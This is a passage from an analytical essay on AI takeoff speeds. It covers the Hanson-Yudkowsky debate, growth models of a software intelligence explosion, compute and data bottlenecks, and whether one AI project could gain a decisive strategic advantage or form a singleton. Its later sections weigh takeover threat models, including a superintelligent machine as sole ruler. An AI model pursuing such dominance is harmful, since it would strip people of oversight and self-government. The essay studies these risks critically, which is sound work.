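In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had a blog debate that centred on where takeoff would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky expected "foom", his word for a fast and local increase in ability in which one AI would become far more intelligent than anything around it within weeks or even hours.

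Hanson accepted that growth can accelerate. Tools help to improve other tools, and he counted up to three episodes in history when such mutual improvement had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. But he doubted that one small group could keep the gains to itself. He illustrated this doubt with an imaginary company, UberTool, that would improve its tools in private, using each to improve the others, until it could emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

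The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he later led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. It had a head start of many years on the most powerful invention of the century, but it did not take over anything. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought tools become effective through thousands of small insights that build up across a large community of makers and users, so he did not think the team had merely missed a few key ideas. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his general picture with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention gave many people a starting point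 for the next.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better mouse makes an engineer a little quicker without changing the engineer's brain. An AI that improves AI changes the very system that makes the improvements. He called this property recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He cited the human brain as his precedent for a takeover. In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that self-improvement would probably jump when AIs became able to do AI theory, and that many things would have to go exactly right for the process to be slow. A reader objected that each improvement also makes the system more complex, and that this complexity might grow faster than the system's ability to understand itself.

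Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their debate's reputation suggests. Hanson listed factors that help the best competitor pull further ahead of the rest: unequal resources, early wins that make later wins more likely, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence narrow the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added recursivity. He placed most of the weight on recursivity and the advantage from early wins. Hanson replied that he could not see why an AI would accumulate advantage more than a human team with good tools.

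Modern AI does not fit Hanson's or Yudkowsky's picture very well. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubts, in which an AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and find one big innovation in software architecture. But Chan and colleagues note that today's leading developers are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Hanson was right that progress would draw on a large community and many improvements. But a company of this size needs a much smaller leap than UberTool did to matter to the whole world. Nobody had tested Yudkowsky's point about recursivity in 2008, because no AI could do AI research.

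### Two local takeoffs, step by step

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, still defends something near Yudkowsky's original picture. In *Foom and Doom* (2025) he supposes that large language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, will. His scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. A small team works on such an algorithm. The early results look unimpressive beside commercial language models, so few people pay attention.
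2. The team finds the missing pieces, and the system begins to do impressive things. Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is then at most about 30 person-years of research away, which a hundred researchers could in principle finish in under four months.
3. The system is cheap to run. It may need no more than about one chip for each human-equivalent mind, including the computing power to keep learning as it works, so its owners can run large numbers of copies without a giant data centre.
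4. It enters a world that looks much like the present one. It still has to learn facts that it could not have worked out, but it learns far faster than people do.

The speed here comes from a human discovery and does not depend on AI improving AI. The scenario is only as likely as the existence of an algorithm that is simple, needs little computing power and is vastly better than what came before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker versions of any new method to come first. Developers would combine them with language models and run them on huge clusters, probably more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Large companies would then have warning and a head start. His objection seems right for a method that works better with more computing power, as most have so far. It is weaker if the method does nothing useful until it is complete.

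*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, doesn't require such a discovery at the outset. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI systems mainly to do AI research.

By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would with human researchers alone. In January 2027, a successor raises the pace to three times normal. In March, OpenBrain develops a system that programs better than any person, and it runs 200,000 copies. The pace rises only to about four times normal, because programming is not the only limit on research. By September, the company has an AI that surpasses its best human researchers. It runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year of algorithmic progress every week, even though they spend much of their time waiting for computing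 power. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year, while the outside world sees some of the products but little of the acceleration.

A self-assessment from early 2026 compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most other predictions were on schedule. Stretching the whole timeline in the same proportion, which is a simple calculation and not a forecast, would put the superhuman programmer in early 2028 and superintelligence in the spring of 2029, about fourteen months apart instead of nine. In the story, AI had barely begun to speed up research in 2025, so the accuracy of that year's predictions reveals little about whether progress would later accelerate as described.

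The definitions sort the two scenarios differently:

| | Bostrom's categories | Christiano's test | Chan and colleagues' intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Byrnes's scenario** | Moderate, or fast if the last step is very short | Fast | Not at first, because people make the breakthrough |
| ***AI 2027*** | Moderate | Fast | Yes |

*AI 2027* describes a takeoff with no single great jump, and its length is "moderate" in Bostrom's classification, but it contains nearly everything people fear about a fast takeoff. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, describes a similar mixture in Kokotajlo's views. He expects significant changes in the world beforehand and no sudden discontinuity, but thinks one project could still get massively ahead.

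### The years 2023 to 2026

Takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, begins when AI reaches human level, and most researchers do not think it has. A few believe that it did with the models of early September 2026, but they can already rule out a fast takeoff in his sense, because no superintelligence followed within days.

Christiano's test can't be settled yet either. World output has been growing at a few percent a year, far short of the 19 percent a year needed to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2029 and output then doubled within a year, a four-year doubling could have come first only if an extraordinary boom had started almost at once. Kokotajlo reasons this way and expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although recent AI progress has been fairly smooth. The sooner superintelligence is expected, the more likely the takeoff is to count as fast by this test, even without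 a sudden jump in AI progress.

The acceleration Chan and colleagues mean is easier to look for, because it concerns AI progress itself. They describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *AI capabilities progress has sped up* report scores of about 126 for the best model of March 2023, 150 for the best of August 2025, and 167 for the best of September 2026. Since April 2024 the index has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before.

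Task length, the measure described earlier, has doubled about every three months since 2024, while the index has risen 15 points a year. Each doubling therefore corresponds to about four index points, so a steady climb on the index is an exponential rise in task length. The rise in task length seems more dramatic largely because of the units, and neither scale is more correct. A change in the rate on either scale would indicate an explosion. Both rates increased by a factor of about two around 2024, but compressing two years of progress into two months would take a factor of twelve.

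It is hard to tell whether growth in task length accelerated again in 2026, because the best models have reached the range above 16 hours. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers measurements in that range unreliable with its present tasks.

AI labour can hardly explain the change of 2024. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI systems still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025. By May 2026 they wrote over 80 percent. If writing code had been the main limit on AI progress, growth in Epoch's index should have accelerated sharply between those dates, but it did not. Either the extra code has not yet mattered much, or it has mattered but the remaining problems have become harder at about the same rate, which would mean that both halves of Bostrom's ratio have been rising together.

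## Whether AI doing AI research could cause a fast takeoff

Writing code is only part of AI research, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on what would happen if AI did nearly all of the research, including choosing what to try and interpreting the results.

### The feedback loop

Suppose an AI can do research about as well as the people who built it. Its owner runs many copies, and the copies find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power. The owner can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger group looks for the next improvement. The copies might instead make the AI better at research, so that each one contributes more.

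Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it closes this loop quickly. A developer can use an improved program almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to put to use because it depends on factories and data centres. Engineers have long used fast computers to design faster ones, but people still did most of the work in each round. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

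People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, but that term covers everything from mild feedback to full autonomy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even without more human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

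### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

rate of change of A = c × E<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the output. If it is less than 1, doubling them adds less than that, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at zero, a team of fixed size would improve A by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as A grows.

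When people do the research, E depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of E gives

rate of change of A = c × A<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup> = c × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as A grows. If they are equal, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the rate falls as A grows.

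For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio λ/β** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Exponent 1+λ−β** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| **First four doublings, in months** | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1 |
| **Time for ten doublings** | About 3 years | About 10 years |

At a steady six months per doubling, ten doublings would take five years.

The literature uses r for two different quantities in this table. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Cunningham and colleagues use both quantities under other names. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but an r of 1.5 in one paper may be an r of 1.2 in another. Here r always means the ratio.

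The value of r determines whether the pace keeps rising, but not how high it starts. Suppose automation took a company from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of two million. With λ at 0.6, the formula would raise the pace of software progress about 63-fold at once. Even if r were 0.75 and the pace then fell with every doubling, it would stay above the old level for a long time. This result depends on the formula's assumption that a thousand times as many researchers could find useful work on the same chips.

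The formula also includes the number of copies but not how intelligent they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says it describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency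 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the estimates for language models and computer vision beside an older estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

The data behind the estimates of r are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Computing power was also growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates too high for a takeoff on fixed chips. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

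Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent rate at which better software has doubled the efficiency of training. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

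This calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays at its historical level, and that shortages of computing power or data don't slow the work. It also assumes that a gain in training efficiency has the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas both Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ cannot exceed 1. This high estimate may be another sign that some of the output attributed to researchers in the data came from their computers. The value matters because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

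### Whether ideas run out

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, points to fields where exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvement. In chess, one of his examples, programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line over the decades, while the computing power they use has grown exponentially.

Ord observes that this kind of comparison depends on the scale. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, playing strength, where a player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. A straight line in ratings is therefore exponential growth in strength. Neither scale is the true one, so the chess record alone can't show that returns to intelligence are low. The useful measure would be how much more research a better AI gets done, which chess ratings don't provide.

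François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists invent instruments, mathematics and computers that help later scientists, and their numbers have grown exponentially. Yet he judged that science advances at a roughly steady pace, because discoveries get harder and a larger community spends more of its effort on communication. In the growth model, his claim amounts to a high β and a low λ. The history he describes is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. But a discovery in physics does not produce proportionally more physicists, whereas doubling the efficiency of AI systems that do research doubles their number. The AI workforce might therefore grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which human science could not do.

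The acceleration could not last forever. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but they don't know how far off those limits are. Some limits are close. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code already using 50 percent of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. They also consider an AI that speeds up only one part of model training. If training requires two processes that cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. They expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

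### Computing power for experiments

To test most ideas, researchers have to train models with and without a change and compare the results, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 10 percent of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

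How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe the trade-off with a parameter, ρ. If labour L and experimental computing power K have equal weight, research output is

(0.5 × L<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5 × K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

When ρ is negative, output depends on having both inputs. As labour grows without limit, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and output levels off at 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup> × K. If both inputs start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the starting level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar ceiling, 30 times, for an unlimited supply of godlike AI researchers. Progress would stop accelerating at that point, but a year's worth would by then take about 12 days. If ρ is −1, the ceiling is only twice the starting level, and adding AI researchers would not cause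 a fast takeoff.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use differences in the relative prices of labour and experimental computing power to measure how far one can replace the other. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

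The bottleneck may be mild. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and AI might improve those predictions. In an online discussion of Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The author found this compelling against the simple formula, but less so if the scarce input is experiments at nearly full scale. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more productive. If experiments have to keep pace with those runs, the saving does not remove the bottleneck.

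Much past software progress was also possible only because computing power was growing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that depend on scale and only a factor of about 2.6 from changes that don't. If future ideas are similar, a large workforce of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find many improvements that it could not yet use. This seems to me the most serious objection to extrapolating past progress, because it casts doubt on the rate that the growth model takes as its starting point.

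Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more computing power. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall AI progress at its current pace.

Total AI computing power is still growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. But local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so a company can't count on overcoming a shortage of computing power by spending more.

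### Data, human work and waiting

Internet text is also running short. Chan and colleagues expect its supply to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers work around these limits by having a model generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Much AI research suits this method because a computer can test whether a change makes a model learn faster, whereas testing an idea in biology may take months of laboratory work.

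AI that does AI research might rapidly improve at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving itself, so it could become superhuman at AI development but remain mediocre at work where success is hard to check. Such an AI might still discover a more general way of learning and then become a superintelligence.

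Some research tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. At 99 percent, it would go a hundred times as fast, so the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Their model also includes hardware research and an economy that reinvests its gains, so it does not show that software alone would be enough.

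Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, regardless of how many researchers are available. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. But these remedies may not be enough in the fastest scenarios. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If each new model still needed a three-month training run, software would have to improve about 64-fold from one model to the next to keep up that pace.

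### Why growth would not become infinite

In the example with β at 0.4, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. On a graph, A climbs towards a vertical line (an asymptote), which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. His paper shows that the result also depends on the unrealistic assumption that each improvement feeds back into research instantly.

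Real improvements come in rounds, because researchers must design a change, build the new system and put it to work before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at every date, however large the gains are.

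Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Generations lasting two years, one year, six months and so on would meet the first condition, because they total four years. Generations lasting one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit even though they become arbitrarily short. In that case, no improvement per generation, however large, could produce a singularity.

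He thinks it highly unlikely that the time between AI generations can shrink arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but such changes soon run out unless the model itself improves. Better initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chipmaking technology could take decades.

This rules out infinity but still allows a fast takeoff. If every round took a month and doubled A, A would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If the improvement per round kept growing, progress would be faster than exponential even with rounds of constant length. Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would start from today's exponential growth, accelerate while AI shortened the rounds, continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

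An intelligence explosion could stop at a modest level. Ord mentions that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each limit AI to a level far below the best possible intelligence. His theorem doesn't establish whether those limits are above or below superintelligence, or how long the fast phase would last. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, because these strongly influence how an explosion would unfold.

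### Efficiency and capability

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, illustrates the problem with merely counting AI copies with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

In a paper dated 27 October 2026, Tadepalli divides research into tasks. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Getting better at a task that AI could already do also counts as efficiency.

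A self-sustaining explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the limit. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do slow everything down. For example, an AI that writes the code for a thousand experiments still has to wait for someone to decide which ones are worth running. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow.

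Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On a natural-log scale, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07, barely above 1.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI can complete, using METR's data. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Given his estimate of how work is spread across short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work people still do. He calculates a return of 3.45 from these figures and an assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another.

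To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, and only efficiency fell short in another 37 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower return in 80 percent of cases. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

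The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, perhaps the largest obstacle to an explosion, so it may overstate the chance of one. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as an efficiency gain. If AI can acquire such judgement, or automate research completely, the model may understate how much progress could accelerate.

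### Whether the loop is already self-sustaining

AI companies report large changes in how they do research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from staff writing code on laptops to agents that can write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

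Anthropic also compared how well its staff and its models choose the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the hard-to-automate part of research than a count of lines of code. But all these figures come from the companies themselves, and they are better measures of how much work AI does than of how much faster research goes.

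Estimates of the speed-up are less certain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about four, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

They use that figure in a rough test of whether the loop sustains itself. On Epoch's index of AI capability, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at about 1, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if productivity quadrupled between the two, the gain was only about 9 percent per point. By this test, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

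That conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the threshold would be about 8 percent and the loop might already have crossed it. The comparison is rough because the two papers define research effort differently. A factor of four is also probably too generous.

The average over 16 points may also hide an increase in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by 10 percent in total and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be nearly 18 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gains from better AI are increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

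Others see little sign of a fast takeoff. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become reliable at many things it now does badly, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. On this view, AI will be far better than people at finding a bug, but software development will still face much the same constraints.

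These obstacles might well make an acceleration die out. But METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by two of the economists behind the 15 percent threshold, finds that the evidence for each obstacle falls short of overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. AI companies could measure this more directly than anyone else, but they have not published how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers, or how that compares with their spending on people and experiments.

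## Whether one system would end up far ahead of all others

If AI speeds up AI research, it may do so for several companies at once. Ten systems that each improve a thousandfold in a year are as evenly matched at the end as they were at the start. One system would end up far ahead only if its developer's lead lasted through the acceleration or grew during it.

Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A power can have one and decline to use it. In the early Cold War only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The blogger pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that President Eisenhower balked at the number of people such a war would kill.

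A holder that did use the advantage could establish a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or many independent agents who all enforce the same code. A good singleton could end arms races, but people under a bad one would have no other country to flee to and no outside power to rescue them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

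### From a short takeoff to a single leader

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's argument for a single winner. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a gap of that size, the follower has time to catch up if takeoff lasts decades, but the leader finishes before the follower begins if it lasts days. If takeoff lasts somewhere between the two, both projects may be taking off at once, but because progress accelerates, a project that started slightly later could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

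In a guest contribution to the same summary, Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world combined, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

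The largest AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars. By Christiano's reasoning, a company with a $100 billion budget would need to become only about a hundred times as productive. One reader of Grace's summary also thought the requirement was too strict, because a project could dominate the world without producing most of the world's goods if it were stronger in a few decisive areas, such as military force.

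### How a lead in months becomes a ratio

Suppose two projects improve along the same path, with the follower L months behind, and that the research ability of each doubles every D months. The leader has then completed L/D doublings that the follower has yet to make, so it is ahead by a factor of 2<sup>L/D</sup>:

| Lead | D = 6 months | D = 3 months | D = 1 month | D = half a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
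| **3 months** | 1.4 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| **4 months** | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16 | 256 |
| **7 months** | 2.2 | 5 | 128 | 16,384 |

If AI ability doubles every six months, a project with a four-month lead and its nearest rival are close competitors. If ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the project 256 times as capable as its rival. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even when the nearest rival is only a few months behind.

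The doubling time would shrink to two weeks gradually, however, as it does in the calculation by Chan and colleagues described earlier. If a rival starts four months after the leader, it is behind by a factor of almost two when the leader's acceleration begins. After 17 months, the leader is progressing ten times as fast as at the start, and its lead has grown to about 18-fold. Using the doubling time at that point, the formula would give a lead of more than 400-fold, because it assumes that the leader moved at its latest speed for the whole four months.

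Both calculations also assume that the projects have equal computing power and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

### Research ability and power

A project with 256 times the research ability of its rival would be less than 256 times as powerful, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If they do so to the degree assumed in the earlier example, with λ at 0.6, then 256 times as much research labour produces only about 28 times as much research.

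More of the lead would be lost in turning research into power. According to Pimpale, a new weapon may require large amounts of energy and slow physical experiments, an army has to fit it into existing forces, and it may fail when first used in the field. The victim might also retaliate. A country that could still launch a few nuclear missiles after a surprise attack might deter an enemy with a hundred times its research ability. A decisive advantage would have to remove the victim's ability or will to strike back, or make the attacker safe from the response.

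Power therefore depends more on thresholds than on ratios. Even the American atomic monopoly may not have been decisive. Another reader of Grace's summary points out that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might also have survived losing a few cities.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, takes the opposite view. It predicts that whoever leads on superintelligence will completely dominate those without it, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would work for the leader. This could be true if they invented a way to disarm a nuclear state before it could respond, but their number alone doesn't show that they would.

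Who controls the copies also matters. Grace notes that all the running copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without having any strategic advantage, because they might work for different owners. Most technologies have spread among different owners.

### Whether a slow takeoff could also produce a winner

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a slow takeoff would not be safe from domination by a single project, although many people infer from Christiano's objection that it would be. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still put the chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

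Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight, a modern aircraft could shoot down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. Small, technologically advanced countries conquered large empires. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910.

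If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would amount to the same 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a project might keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries while using everyone else's published work. He expected spying to speed up much less than research, because spying depends on people and institutions. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

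The analogies have weaknesses, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. The German army of 1939 might soon have needed more fuel than the world of 1910 could supply. Most of his examples are also whole countries, whereas a company 30 years ahead of its competitors would still lack an army. He makes an arithmetic slip when he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that pace, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

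He later withdrew the argument because of a different mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The review distinguishes a lead measured in ideas from a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival is three years behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

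Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the time gap shrinks a lot.

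Shared progress can speed everyone up without making any one system dominant, because the ratio 2<sup>L/D</sup> doesn't change if the lead L shrinks in proportion to the doubling time D. A four-month lead with a six-month doubling time gives a factor of 1.6, and so does a ten-day lead with a doubling time of half a month.

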